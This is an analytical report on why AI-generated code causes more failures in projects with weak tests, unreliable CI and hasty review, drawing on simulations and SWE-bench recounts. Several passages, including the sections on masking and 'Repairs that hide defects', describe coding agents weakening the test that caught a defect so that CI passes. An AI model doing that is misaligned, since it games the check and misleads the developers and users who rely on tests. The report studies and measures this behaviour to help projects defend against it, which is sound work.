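# Why AI-Generated Code Is Riskier in Projects with Weak Tests, Unreliable Continuous Integration and Hasty Review

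## What the claim says and the terms it needs

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) defines AI-generated code as code whose content a language model largely produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. This covers anything from a completed line to the output of a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes over many steps with little direction. A common claim is that the same code causes more failures in projects where there are few automated tests, the system that runs them is unreliable and people approve changes in a hurry than it would elsewhere. DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams, makes the broader claim that AI "amplifies what's already there" (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*).

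The claim is about both how code was written and how well the project checks it. People often mistake evidence about one for evidence about both. An invented example helps separate the two and introduces most of the terms.

### One change in two projects

An online shop has a function that charges a customer's card through an outside payment company. Sometimes the company doesn't respond in time, so a developer asks a coding agent to handle that case. The agent adds an error-handling path that logs the timeout error and lets the function finish. But the function then returns the same value as it does after a successful payment, so the shop will ship goods that nobody has paid for. *AIRA* (2026), an inspection framework for AI-generated code, describes such defects as failing quietly, because the code suppresses the error and returns a value that makes it appear to have worked.

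The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development, and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes. The project checks and reviews these changes before merging them into the main branch, the shared version of the code from which it makes releases. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, a pull request shows the diff (the lines added and removed), reviewers' comments, the results of automated checks and a box listing what still blocks a merge, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

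Opening the pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. The tests come from the project's test suite, a collection of automated tests that each run some part of the code and compare the result with an expected one. DORA's *Continuous integration* adds that the tests should be reliable enough that a failure means a real problem and a pass gives grounds for confidence.

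In the strong project, the developer wrote a test for the timeout before handing over the task. The test replaces the payment company with a stand-in that never answers, then checks that the order still counts as unpaid. It runs the agent's new lines and fails because the order counts as paid. The project uses its test suite as a quality gate, an automated check that a change must pass before anyone can merge or release it, so the failure blocks the merge. Even without the test, a reviewer would have had a fair chance of asking what the function returns after a timeout, because the patch is only twenty lines long.

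The weak project has a test for a successful payment but none for a timeout, so no test runs the new lines. CI fails anyway, as it does most days, because another test depends on a slow network. The developer reruns CI and it passes. The agent has also tidied up neighbouring files, and the patch has grown to nine hundred lines. A colleague approves it after four minutes. The defect enters the main branch and goes out with the next release. It is now an escaped defect, one that passes every check and reaches production, the live system that customers use.

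Line coverage puts a number on whether tests run a piece of code. A tool records which lines execute while the suite runs, and line coverage is the share of executable lines that at least one test reached. For a single pull request the more useful figure is diff coverage, which counts only the new lines. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, calculate it as

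diff coverage = covered new lines ÷ (covered new lines + missed new lines),

adding up the lines across all changed files other than the tests themselves. If the agent's patch has 20 executable new lines and tests run 15 of them, its diff coverage is 75%. A project can have 80% coverage overall and still merge a patch with none, since the overall figure mostly describes old code.

### Four ways a check can fail

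A project can have tests, CI and review and still get little protection from them. A check can be missing, weak, optional or distrusted, and each problem needs a different fix.

A check is absent if it never examines the lines in question. It may not exist, like the missing timeout test, or it may exist but not have run. GitHub treats its Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor, and by default the CI workflows on the agent's pull requests don't run until a person approves them, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). This is a security measure, because a workflow may have access to secrets such as passwords, but the workflows supply no test results until they are approved. Skipped jobs are harder to notice. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block a merge, even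 if the check is required.

A weak check runs but misses the defect. Coverage will not reveal this, because it records only that a line executed, not whether a test checked the result. A test that triggers the timeout and confirms only that the program does not crash would give the agent's new lines full coverage, and the unpaid order would still go through. Tests that the agent writes for its own code are a particular risk. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) points out that code and tests from the same model context may share errors, so an agent that has taken "finish without crashing" as the goal is likely to test for exactly that. A check can also be weak because it ran against an old version of the main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a "loose" setting that allows this, so two changes can each pass alone but break something together. A review is weak when the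 reviewer looks at the change but misses the one faulty line among nine hundred.

Whether a failed check blocks a merge depends on the project's settings. On GitHub, a check is optional unless an administrator requires it for the branch, and collaborators can merge even if an optional check fails. By default, even a required check does not bind people with administrator rights. The term "quality gate" can mean either kind of check. *Understanding quality gates*, from the code-analysis toolmaker Sonar, defines a gate as a set of conditions that code passes or fails, and Sonar's *Introduction to quality gates* adds that the result "can be used to block the merge". A gate in this looser sense may only report the result. The strong project relies on gates in the stricter sense, which prevent failing changes from being merged.

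In cases of disbelief, unlike the other cases, the check that catches the defect may work properly, but people have stopped taking failures seriously. The usual cause is false alarms, meaning failed checks on changes that have broken nothing. Many come from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to whole CI runs, whose outcome can change on a rerun of the same code because of, say, an unstable network. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes both kinds of flakiness from genuine, repeatable failures unrelated to the patch, which might happen if somebody else had already broken the main branch. A developer waiting to merge may find it hard to tell which of these has occurred.

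Martin Fowler's *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests* (2011) describes how developers stop trusting a test suite. If 10 of 100 tests are flaky, developers at first check each failure report and see that one of the ten caused it. After a while they stop checking, and then they ignore failures in the 90 sound tests as well. If each flaky test fails on one run in twenty, independently of the others, the suite fails on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the runs in which nothing is wrong. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) notes that the common remedy is to run failing tests again. Rerunning still catches a defect that shows up every time, but a real defect that depends on timing may vanish on the second run, and the developer then merges it, believing the code is sound.

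### The claim in three parts

The claim can now be split into three statements, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. AI-generated changes carry more defects than human-written ones, or arrive in greater volume, or both.
2. Weak projects let a larger share of defects through than strong projects do.
3. The volume of AI-generated changes, or the behaviour of coding agents, lowers the catching power of the checks themselves.

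A simple product shows how they fit together. Let N be the number of changes that people and agents propose each week, d the average number of defects in a change, and s the share of defects that slips past every check. Then

escaped defects per week = N × d × s.

The first statement is that AI raises N or d, the second is that s is larger in weak projects, and the third is that AI raises s.

The second statement, as it stands, applies equally to human-written code. A project without a timeout test will miss the bad return value whether an agent or an employee wrote it. A stronger version, specific to AI, is that language models may produce an unusual number of the quiet defects that poor checks are worst at finding, which would make s in a weak project higher for AI-generated code than for other code. *AIRA* similarly argues that standard review practices are a poor fit for this kind of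 mistake because human developers do not make it at the same rate or in the same form.

The third statement could come true in several ways. Reviewers who face more pull requests have less time for each. More CI runs produce more false alarms per day, even if the flaky tests are no flakier than before, so developers get more practice in ignoring them. An agent told to make a failed CI run pass can repair the code, or it can weaken the test that caught the defect, which Alenezi calls masking. Handing such tasks to agents is now routine. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that passes a failed job to the agent, which pushes a fix and asks the developer for a review, and it gives "fixing tests" as an example of suitable work. Changing a test is often proper, since tests go out of date, and human developers have always been able to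 weaken tests too. Researchers need to measure whether agents weaken tests more often than humans do, or with fewer people watching.

Only the third statement makes the problem compound. If s stays fixed, doubling the incoming defects doubles the escaped ones, and the damage levels off once the use of AI does. If s rises with the volume of AI-generated changes, escaped defects grow faster than that volume. The rise in s also lasts, because a test that an agent weakened in March still misses defects in September, including those in human-written changes, and a team used to pressing rerun will probably not stop in a quieter month. Escaped defects then lead to urgent repairs, which go through the weakened checks with even less time for review.

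### Extra failures and percentage increases

Whether AI "does more damage" in weak projects depends on whether one measures absolute harm, the number of extra failures per week, or relative harm, the percentage increase in failures. As an invented example, suppose a project receives 20 changes a week and one in ten has a defect, which makes 2 defects. After the project adopts a coding agent, it receives 32 changes a week and one in eight has a defect, which makes 4. Suppose also that every escaped defect causes one failure.

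| | Strong project | Weak project | Weak project whose checks also get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defects that escapes | 10% | 60% | 60%, then 75% |
| Failures per week before AI | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Failures per week with AI | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Absolute harm (extra per week) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Relative harm | 100% | 100% | 150% |

If only the first two statements apply, the weak project suffers six times as many extra failures as the strong one, but the same percentage increase. From the same data, an analyst who compares differences (the additive scale) will find a large interaction, while one who compares ratios (the multiplicative scale) will find none. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, discuss both scales and the arguments for using each. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if two factors both cause an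 outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. So if AI adoption and poor checks both cause failures, AI's effect must differ between strong and weak projects on some scale, which makes the bare claim somewhat weaker. It is much less obvious that the percentage increase should be larger in weak projects. If it is, and AI has raised the inflow of defects by the same factor everywhere, then either the checks have got worse or they miss AI-generated defects more often than human-written ones.

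The two measures can rank projects in opposite orders. If a strong project goes from 0.2 failures a week to 0.5 and a weak project goes from 1.2 to 2.4, the strong project has the larger percentage increase (150% against 100%), but the weak project has four times as many extra failures.

Many teams track the change failure rate instead of either number. This rate is the share of deployments (releases to the live system) that cause a failure needing immediate repair, and it changes with the number of deployments as well as with quality. A team that goes from 10 deployments and 2 failures a week to 20 deployments and 3 failures has cut its rate from 20% to 15%, even though it has more failures. For this reason, Alenezi counts failed deployments per week alongside the rate.

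### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculations and simulations start from assumed values for quantities such as N, d and s. They can show what follows from the assumptions and which of them matter most, but not whether real projects have those values. Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause, because an experimenter can give the same agent the same task with stronger and weaker tests and see what changes. However, the tasks are usually small, and no customer depends on the result.

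Pull request and CI records from large numbers of real projects can show how many changes agents propose, how much of the new code the tests execute and how often checks fail, but most end at the merge, so they don't cover later failures in production. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that pooling projects mixes up how agents test with which projects use agents. Suppose agents include tests in 80% of their pull requests in a strong project and 30% in a weak one, while people do so in 70% and 20%. Agents include tests more often in both projects, but if four fifths of the agents' pull requests go to the weak project and four fifths of the people's go to the strong one, the pooled figures are 40% for agents and 60% for people.

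Studies that follow repositories over time can come closer to establishing cause in real projects. They mainly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in projects that adopt AI with the change in similar projects that don't. This removes lasting differences between the groups and trends common to both, but it assumes that without AI the two groups would have changed in parallel. Surveys reach many more kinds of team, including those at companies whose records are private. However, they collect what respondents believe about their own work, and the teams that adopt AI most eagerly may differ from the rest in other ways. An incident report can trace a single defect through every check that should have stopped it, but it doesn't show how often that happens, since people seldom write reports about defects that tests catch.

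## Calculation and simulation: how weak checks let more defects through

In a project that checks its changes with tests and with review, s, the share of defects that escapes, has two parts. If tests catch a share t of the defects and reviewers catch a share r of the remaining ones, s is (1 − t) × (1 − r), which gives

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − t) × (1 − r).

*Prioritization of Software Process Improvements* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) describes COQUALMO, a 1999 model that predicts how many defects remain in a finished product. The model multiplies the number of defects that developers introduce by the shares that automated code analysis, peer review and testing each miss, based on catch rates that a panel of experts estimated. Beckhaus and colleagues used those rates to calculate what a project gains by raising one check one step on a six-level maturity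 scale. Raising testing from the lowest level to the next removes 38% of the coding defects that would otherwise remain, and doing the same for peer review removes 30%. Because the shares multiply, these percentages are the same however good the project's other checks are, but each step removes more defects when the other checks are weak.

### An illustrative example

Two hypothetical projects each receive 100 changes a month with an average of 0.3 defects per change, or 30 defects per project. After both adopt AI, each receives 150 changes a month with an average of 0.4 defects per change, or 60 defects per project.

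| | Weak project | Strong project |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch | 30% | 85% |
| Review catches, of what is left | 20% | 35% |
| Share that escapes | 56% | 9.75% |
| Escaped defects before AI | 16.8 | 2.9 |
| Escaped defects with AI | 33.6 | 5.9 |

With the checks unchanged, escaped defects double in both projects, adding 16.8 a month in the project with weak checks and 2.9 in the one with strong checks.

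Published figures give a rough idea of how plausible the catch rates are. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the average share of defects missed at 45% for tests and 65% for inspections, so the strong project's reviewers are about average. It also cites a rule of thumb that a professional testing group can catch more than 80% of defects over several test stages. Catch rates are lower for AI-generated code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in programs written by language models, even with inputs that trigger the faults and a written specification of the intended behaviour.

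The 85% for the strong project is therefore generous. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams of developers and agents and caps the share of defects that tests catch at about 46%, partly because earlier research found that tests miss many deliberately planted faults even in well-covered projects. With that figure in place of 85%, about 21 defects a month would escape from the strong project after it adopts AI. The weak project would then have 1.6 times as many escapes as the strong one, rather than nearly six times as many, as in the table.

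The doubled inflow is an assumption too. Herbold assigns 0.12 bugs per feature to a mid-level developer, 0.20 to the weakest of his three main agent tiers, and 0.05 and 0.03 to the two stronger tiers. He derives these last two rates from how often recent models fail SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from real open-source projects, and calls them optimistic. At 0.05 bugs per feature, a team would have to produce more than 2.4 times as many features for the inflow of defects to rise. If AI instead halved the inflow, the weak project would benefit most, with 8.4 fewer escapes a month compared with 1.5 fewer in the strong project.

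So far the checks have stayed the same. If reviewers in the weak project can't keep up with 150 changes and their catch rate falls from 20% to 10%, the share of defects that escape rises to 63%, and 37.8 defects get through. That is 21 more than in the month before AI, an increase of 125%. The larger inflow accounts for 16.8 of them and the worse review for 4.2. The weak project's increase is now larger than the strong one's in percentage terms as well as in number.

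The extra 4.2 is modest because the reviewers were catching little to begin with. A project that starts with strong checks and lets them decay can see a steeper percentage rise in escapes than one whose checks were always poor. If the strong project's tests slipped from 85% to 75%, the share of defects they miss would go from 15% to 25%, and escapes would rise by two thirds, from 5.9 to about 9.8. The same ten-point drop in the weak project's tests would increase its escapes by only 14%.

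### When tests and reviewers miss the same defects

Multiplying the two shares is correct only if reviewers are as good at finding the defects that tests miss as they are at finding any others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out what happens otherwise. They give each possible fault a difficulty for each check, meaning the probability that the check misses it. Across all faults,

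share both miss = (share tests miss × share review misses) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if tests and reviewers tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses.

Suppose half of the defects in the weak project are obvious and half are subtle. Tests catch 60% of the obvious defects and none of the subtle ones, which averages to 30%. Reviewers catch 40% of the obvious defects and none of the subtle ones, which averages to 20%. Then 62% of defects escape instead of 56%, and with AI that means 37.2 defects instead of 33.6. If reviewers instead catch 40% of the subtle defects and none of the obvious ones, only 50% escape, or 30 defects.

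The error can be larger where checks are strong. Suppose the strong project's tests catch every obvious defect and 70% of the subtle ones, while its reviewers catch 70% of the obvious ones and no subtle ones. The averages are still 85% and 35%, but 9 defects escape instead of 5.9, because the reviewers catch only defects that the tests also catch.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that applying the same check twice never works better than it would if the two passes missed faults independently, and works worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. A fault that the first pass missed is probably a hard one, so the second pass will probably miss it too. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have a similar weakness.

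In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks. They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers and failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote before any code existed exposed 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. One reason, described in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), is that a model can mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write a test that requires it.

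In the formula, a drop from 25% to 14% lets about 15% more defects past the tests. This drop probably matters most in projects with few other tests, where the agent's tests may be the only ones that run its new lines.

### A simulated delivery pipeline

The formula leaves out queues, releases and repairs. Alenezi adds them in a discrete-event simulation, a program that moves from one event (such as the end of a review) to the next and draws uncertain outcomes at random. Each team has eight developers and is simulated for a year after a four-week warm-up. Every change goes through the same steps, but the low-capability and high-capability teams differ in test automation, review capacity, change size and the platform they use for deployment, fault detection and rollback.

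1. **Authoring.** A developer starts a new change as soon as the last one is done. With AI a change takes 40% less time to write, has 50% more lines and has 35% more defects per line, so it carries about twice as many defects as a human-written one (1.5 × 1.35). The high-capability team keeps changes small and holds the growth in length to 15%, which brings the multiple down to about 1.6.
2. **Review queue.** The change waits for one of two reviewers in the low-capability team, or one of four in the high-capability team. A reviewer has a 35% chance of catching each defect in a human-written change of up to 100 lines. The chance falls as the change gets longer, and by a further fifth if AI wrote it, so in a 400-line AI-generated change it is 14%.
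3. **Continuous integration.** The test suite catches 55% of the remaining defects in the low-capability team and 85% in the high-capability team. After a failed run, a developer or an agent makes a repair.
4. **Batched deployment.** A release leaves every 16 working hours in the low-capability team and every 2 in the high-capability team. It carries every change that has been waiting.
5. **Failure.** Each escaped defect has a 30% chance of causing trouble at once, and one such defect is enough to make the whole deployment fail. Some of the other defects surface later as bugs, after 80 hours on average, and each of these needs an unplanned deployment to fix it.
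6. **Recovery.** The team notices the failure, looks for the cause, and then rolls the release back or deploys a repair. The search takes longer if the deployment held many changes or if AI-generated code was at fault.

Alenezi ran each scenario 100 times. The table compares teams without AI to teams where AI generates three quarters of changes but agents do no repairs or operations work.

| | Low-capability, no AI | Low-capability, 75% AI-generated | High-capability, no AI | High-capability, 75% AI-generated |
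|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | 23.5% | 31.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Failed deployments per week | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| All deployments per week | 3.6 | 5.2 | 17.8 | 19.5 |

The change failure rate rises by 7.9 percentage points for the low-capability team and 1.5 for the high-capability team. The relative increase is larger for the high-capability team, at 84% compared with 34%. Alenezi concludes that whether DORA's description of AI as an amplifier holds depends on whether one measures the increase in absolute or relative terms.

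The weekly counts explain most of the reversal. Failed deployments roughly double in both teams, much as escaped defects did in the invented example, rising by 0.79 a week in the low-capability team and 0.32 in the high-capability team. But the change failure rate divides failures by all deployments, and the low-capability team's deployments rise by 44%. That increase consists entirely of repairs, because the team makes 2.5 planned releases a week with or without AI. The extra repairs enlarge the denominator and make the failure rate look better than it otherwise would. The high-capability team's deployments rise by only 10%, so its failure rate reflects nearly the whole increase in failures.

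### How much comes from volume alone

AI-generated code affects the simulated teams in six ways: developers write faster, changes get longer, each line has more defects, review takes longer, reviewers catch less, and diagnosis takes longer. To measure each effect's contribution, Alenezi ran all 64 combinations of the effects switched on or off and averaged what each one added across them, a method called Shapley decomposition.

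Faster writing contributes most to the rise in the change failure rate, although it does not affect the quality of any single change. It raises the rate by 14.3% of its starting value in the low-capability team and 37.9% in the high-capability team. The release schedule stays the same, so each release contains more changes and is more likely to include at least one that fails. Longer changes add 12.6% and 15.0% respectively. The higher number of defects per line adds 7.6% in the low-capability team but 31.2% in the high-capability team, which had few defects from other sources.

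These figures depend on developers always having more work to do and spending any time saved on more changes. A real team might use the time for something else. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, but the count does not show how many of these replaced changes that people would have made anyway.

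Alenezi therefore ran a variant with fixed demand, in which AI shortens the writing of each change but developers start new ones at the old pace. The change failure rate still rises, from 23.5% to 29.6% in the low-capability team and from 1.8% to 2.5% in the high-capability team. Failed deployments rise by 57% and 42%, respectively. The weaker team has the larger increase in failures on both scales, probably because it lets AI make changes 50% longer, compared with 15% in the high-capability team. This part of the difference comes from working habits that limit how many defects enter the pipeline, rather than from the checks that catch them.

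### Which capabilities reduce the added failures

Another experiment separates the effects of the four capabilities. AI writes three quarters of the changes, and agents also do part of the testing, repair and operations work. This use of AI adds 0.90 failed deployments a week for a team that is weak in all four capabilities and 0.47 for a team that is strong in all four. Alenezi ran every combination of weak and strong capabilities and divided the difference among the four as before.

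| Capability | Effect on the failed deployments that AI adds, per week | Effect on the change failure rate that AI adds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | −0.33 | −2.0 |
| Test automation | −0.32 | +0.7 |
| Review capacity | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Platform | +0.22 | −4.7 |

Only small batches and test automation reduce the number of failures. A better platform mainly spreads the failures over more deployments, which makes it look like the best investment to a team that watches its change failure rate. Test automation looks slightly harmful on the same measure because it prevents defects that would have needed repair deployments. The total number of deployments falls, and the remaining failures are a larger share of it.

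The zero result for review capacity needs more caution. In the simulation, extra reviewers shorten the queue but catch no more defects, because a reviewer's chance of catching a defect depends only on the length of the change and whether AI wrote it. Under that rule, more reviewers could hardly have prevented failures, so the result is not evidence that review capacity has little effect on quality in real teams.

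### Repairs that hide defects

When a CI run fails because of a real defect, a simulated agent repairing the failure has a 15% chance of hiding the defect, for example by weakening the test that found it. Agents also write extra tests, which at full use catch 40% of the defects that the existing suite misses. In one of Alenezi's scenarios, people write all the code, agents make three quarters of the repairs, and the extra tests are scaled to match. Failed deployments fell from 0.85 to 0.81 a week in the low-capability team but rose from 0.31 to 0.41 in the high-capability team.

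This result follows from the settings. The high-capability team's own tests miss 15% of the defects that reach them. The agents' extra tests reduce that to 10.5%, but the agents also hide about a ninth (0.75 × 0.15) of the 89.5% that the tests now catch, or 10.1% of the total. As a result, 20.6% of defects get past CI, up from 15%. In the low-capability team, the tests miss 45%. The extra tests reduce this to 31.5% and the hidden defects add 7.7%, so 39.2% get past CI, which is still an improvement on 45%. A stronger test suite leaves fewer defects for the extra tests to find and more detected defects for the agents to hide.

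By the same arithmetic, agents do net harm in the high-capability team once they hide more than about 7% of the defects they are supposed to repair, and in the low-capability team once they hide more than about 26%. Alenezi's own runs with varied settings also show that the share of defects hidden is decisive for the high-capability team. Agents lowered that team's change failure rate in every run where they hid fewer than 5% of defects, but in only 2.5% of runs where they hid 20% or more.

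Nobody has measured the real rate, and Alenezi lists it among the quantities most worth measuring. The simulation also assumes that only agents hide defects. If human developers hide them at a similar rate, handing the repairs to agents makes less difference than these results suggest.

With AI-generated code and agents together, both at three quarters, failed deployments rise from 0.85 to 1.78 a week in the low-capability team and from 0.31 to 0.84 in the high-capability team. The increase is again larger in absolute terms for the low-capability team, but the high-capability team has the larger percentage increase, at about 170% against 110%. This time the denominator does not explain the difference in percentages.

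### What the simulation leaves out

Alenezi chose the settings that describe AI with related studies in mind or assumed them; none was measured directly. Alenezi then tested 600 random combinations from wide ranges, including some in which AI-generated code has fewer defects per line than human code. AI-generated code raised the change failure rate in about 97% of the combinations for both teams. As Alenezi points out, this doesn't mean that the result has a 97% chance of being true, because Alenezi chose the ranges and varying the settings cannot reveal a mechanism that is missing from the model.

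The simulation omits two mechanisms that matter for weak projects, one of which is developers' loss of trust in CI. In the simulation, 5% of CI runs fail because of flakiness, and each such failure wastes six minutes. The simulated developers never get used to pressing rerun or start to ignore real failures, so the test suite catches the same share of defects at the end of the year as at the start. In the formula, a developer who merges despite a real failure has the same effect as an agent that hides one, because in both cases the defect escapes even though the tests found it.

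The simulation also leaves out hurried approval. When every change in the low-capability team is AI-generated, the review queue overflows and changes wait 72 hours on average, but the simulated reviewers still catch as large a share of defects as they would with an empty queue. They never skim a change to clear the backlog or approve one unread.

Herbold's simulation does let review get worse under load, although its reviewers are agents. Each starts from a base catch rate, which the model multiplies by

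1 − 0.1 × ln(features to review ÷ review agents + 1).

The multiplier is 0.93 with one feature per review agent and 0.76 with ten. From a base rate of 82%, the catch rate falls from about 76% to 62%, so 1.6 times as many defects survive review. The 0.1 is an assumption, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change, lowers the catch rate further and makes agents introduce more bugs.

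Herbold used the model to search for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios. On average these teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. This is what a team ought to spend, and a weak project by definition has not made that investment. The result also assumes that when the simulated agents inspect the code again before a release, they have the same chance of finding a bug as they did when they first missed it. Herbold acknowledges that this is optimistic, and Littlewood and colleagues' result implies that a second pass of the same kind would usually find less.

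Some evidence from real teams suggests that review suffers as AI use grows. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics to software teams, which compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption across 22,000 developers. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Other things may have changed between the two periods. The increase in unreviewed merges may also have had only a small effect on how many defects review catches. If one pull request in ten went unreviewed before, and that share grew by 31.3%, about 13 in 100 would go unreviewed afterwards, which would lower the average catch rate of review by only about 3%. For the catch rate to fall from 20% to 10%, as in the invented example, half of all changes would have to be merged unread, or reviewers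 would have to read everything but catch half as many defects.

Both omissions probably make the simulation underestimate how many defects the low-capability team lets through, since distrusted tests and overloaded reviewers are more common where tests are poor and reviewers are few. Measuring the size of this error would require field data.

### How many teams a field study would need

Alenezi also used the simulation to estimate how large such a study would need to be. He generated 5,000 teams of varying capability, of which 30% never adopted AI and the rest adopted it at staggered dates. He then drew smaller groups from them and checked how often a difference-in-differences analysis found the effect he had built in. That frequency is the study's statistical power, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

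With 48 teams followed for a year, the analysis detected the average rise in the change failure rate, about four percentage points, 89% of the time. Showing that the rise depends on a team's capability required many more teams. The true effect was 5.6 points in the less capable half of the teams and 2.8 points in the more capable half. The analysis detected this difference 61% of the time with 192 teams and 91% of the time with 384.

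These numbers hold only if researchers know exactly when each team adopted AI and record every failure correctly. Real records are less accurate, so a real study would need more teams. It would need fewer if loss of trust and hurried approval widen the gap between weak and strong teams. The estimate also applies to a difference in percentage points. A study of relative increases would need a separate calculation and, judging by Alenezi's results, might find the larger effect in the stronger teams. Alenezi found only one published study that tracks change failure rate alongside lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, and it covers only 42 changes by a single team.

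## Controlled tests: what agents get wrong when passing tests is the only check

Controlled tests can measure how many defects a test suite misses, a number that simulations have to assume. An agent receives a copy of a real project with a description of a bug or feature, and writes a patch. Researchers run the benchmark's tests on each patch, then judge the same patches that passed by a stricter standard, such as extra tests, hidden security tests or the opinion of the project's maintainers. Patches that pass the first check but fail the second are the ones a project would merge by mistake if it required only passing tests.

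Most of this work uses SWE-bench, whose tasks are issues already resolved in Python projects, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness. The tests for each task come from the project itself and include those a developer added with the original fix. The agent never sees those added tests. These suites are better than a weak project's in one respect, because they include a test for the behaviour that the agent has to change.

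### Recounting the passes

Early recounts of SWE-bench scores found that some passes should not have counted. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) cut the score of an agent using GPT-4 from 12.47% to 5.49%, though many of the passes it removed were on issues whose text already contained the solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers ran all of the developers' existing tests, 7.8% of the passing patches from three agents turned out to be wrong.

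In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stronger tests, then ran them on the 11,041 patches with which the 30 top-ranked agents had passed SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of value. The researchers also read 100 of the patches that failed the new tests. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

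These counts give a rough estimate of t, the share of defects that tests catch. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of them. If every patch rejected in either round was wrong, the original tests caught 3,959 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 64%.

That estimate may be too low, because some of the new tests may demand too much. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the human fix, and corrected those tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, later rechecked 60 of the rejected Django patches and relabelled 8 as correct. For the other 52, a language model classified the behaviour that the failing test checked as not required by the issue in 32 cases, unclear in 14 and clearly required in only 6. If the unclear cases count as defects and the same proportions hold for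 other projects, a third of the 2,184 rejections stand, and the original tests caught about 84% of the wrong patches. However, bug reports rarely list every input that the code must handle, and behaviour they leave out may still matter to users, so the true figure probably lies between the earlier estimate and 84%.

Reading a test suite reveals fewer weaknesses than attacking it does. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark, and repaired or removed 480. They listed insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34. One of those tasks asked for a cache, a store of recent results, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the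 same tasks, and engineers found them in 9.4%. But when Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

Dan and colleagues found the opposite fault far more often. In 141 tasks, the tests required something missing from the instructions, so they could reject a correct patch. Strengthening a test suite risks adding more tests of that kind. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this on SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The researchers had 484 patches that passed the existing tests but were shown to be wrong by a concrete counterexample. They kept a new test only if the human fix and all other patches not known to be wrong passed it. The tests they kept rejected 264 of the 484 patches. For 81 tasks, they kept no new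 test, most often because every passing patch except the human fix was wrong, which left no second solution to show that a test was fair.

Agents have improved since Yu and colleagues collected their patches. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. At that pass rate, the benchmark's tests can hardly separate good patches from bad ones. Only another recount would show how many of the passing patches are wrong.

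### What maintainers make of passing patches

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests, most of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the results. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human patches, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

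This gap is much larger than the one the extra tests revealed, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Some of the patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. The maintainers had no CI results, which may have made them more cautious.

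### Working code that is not secure

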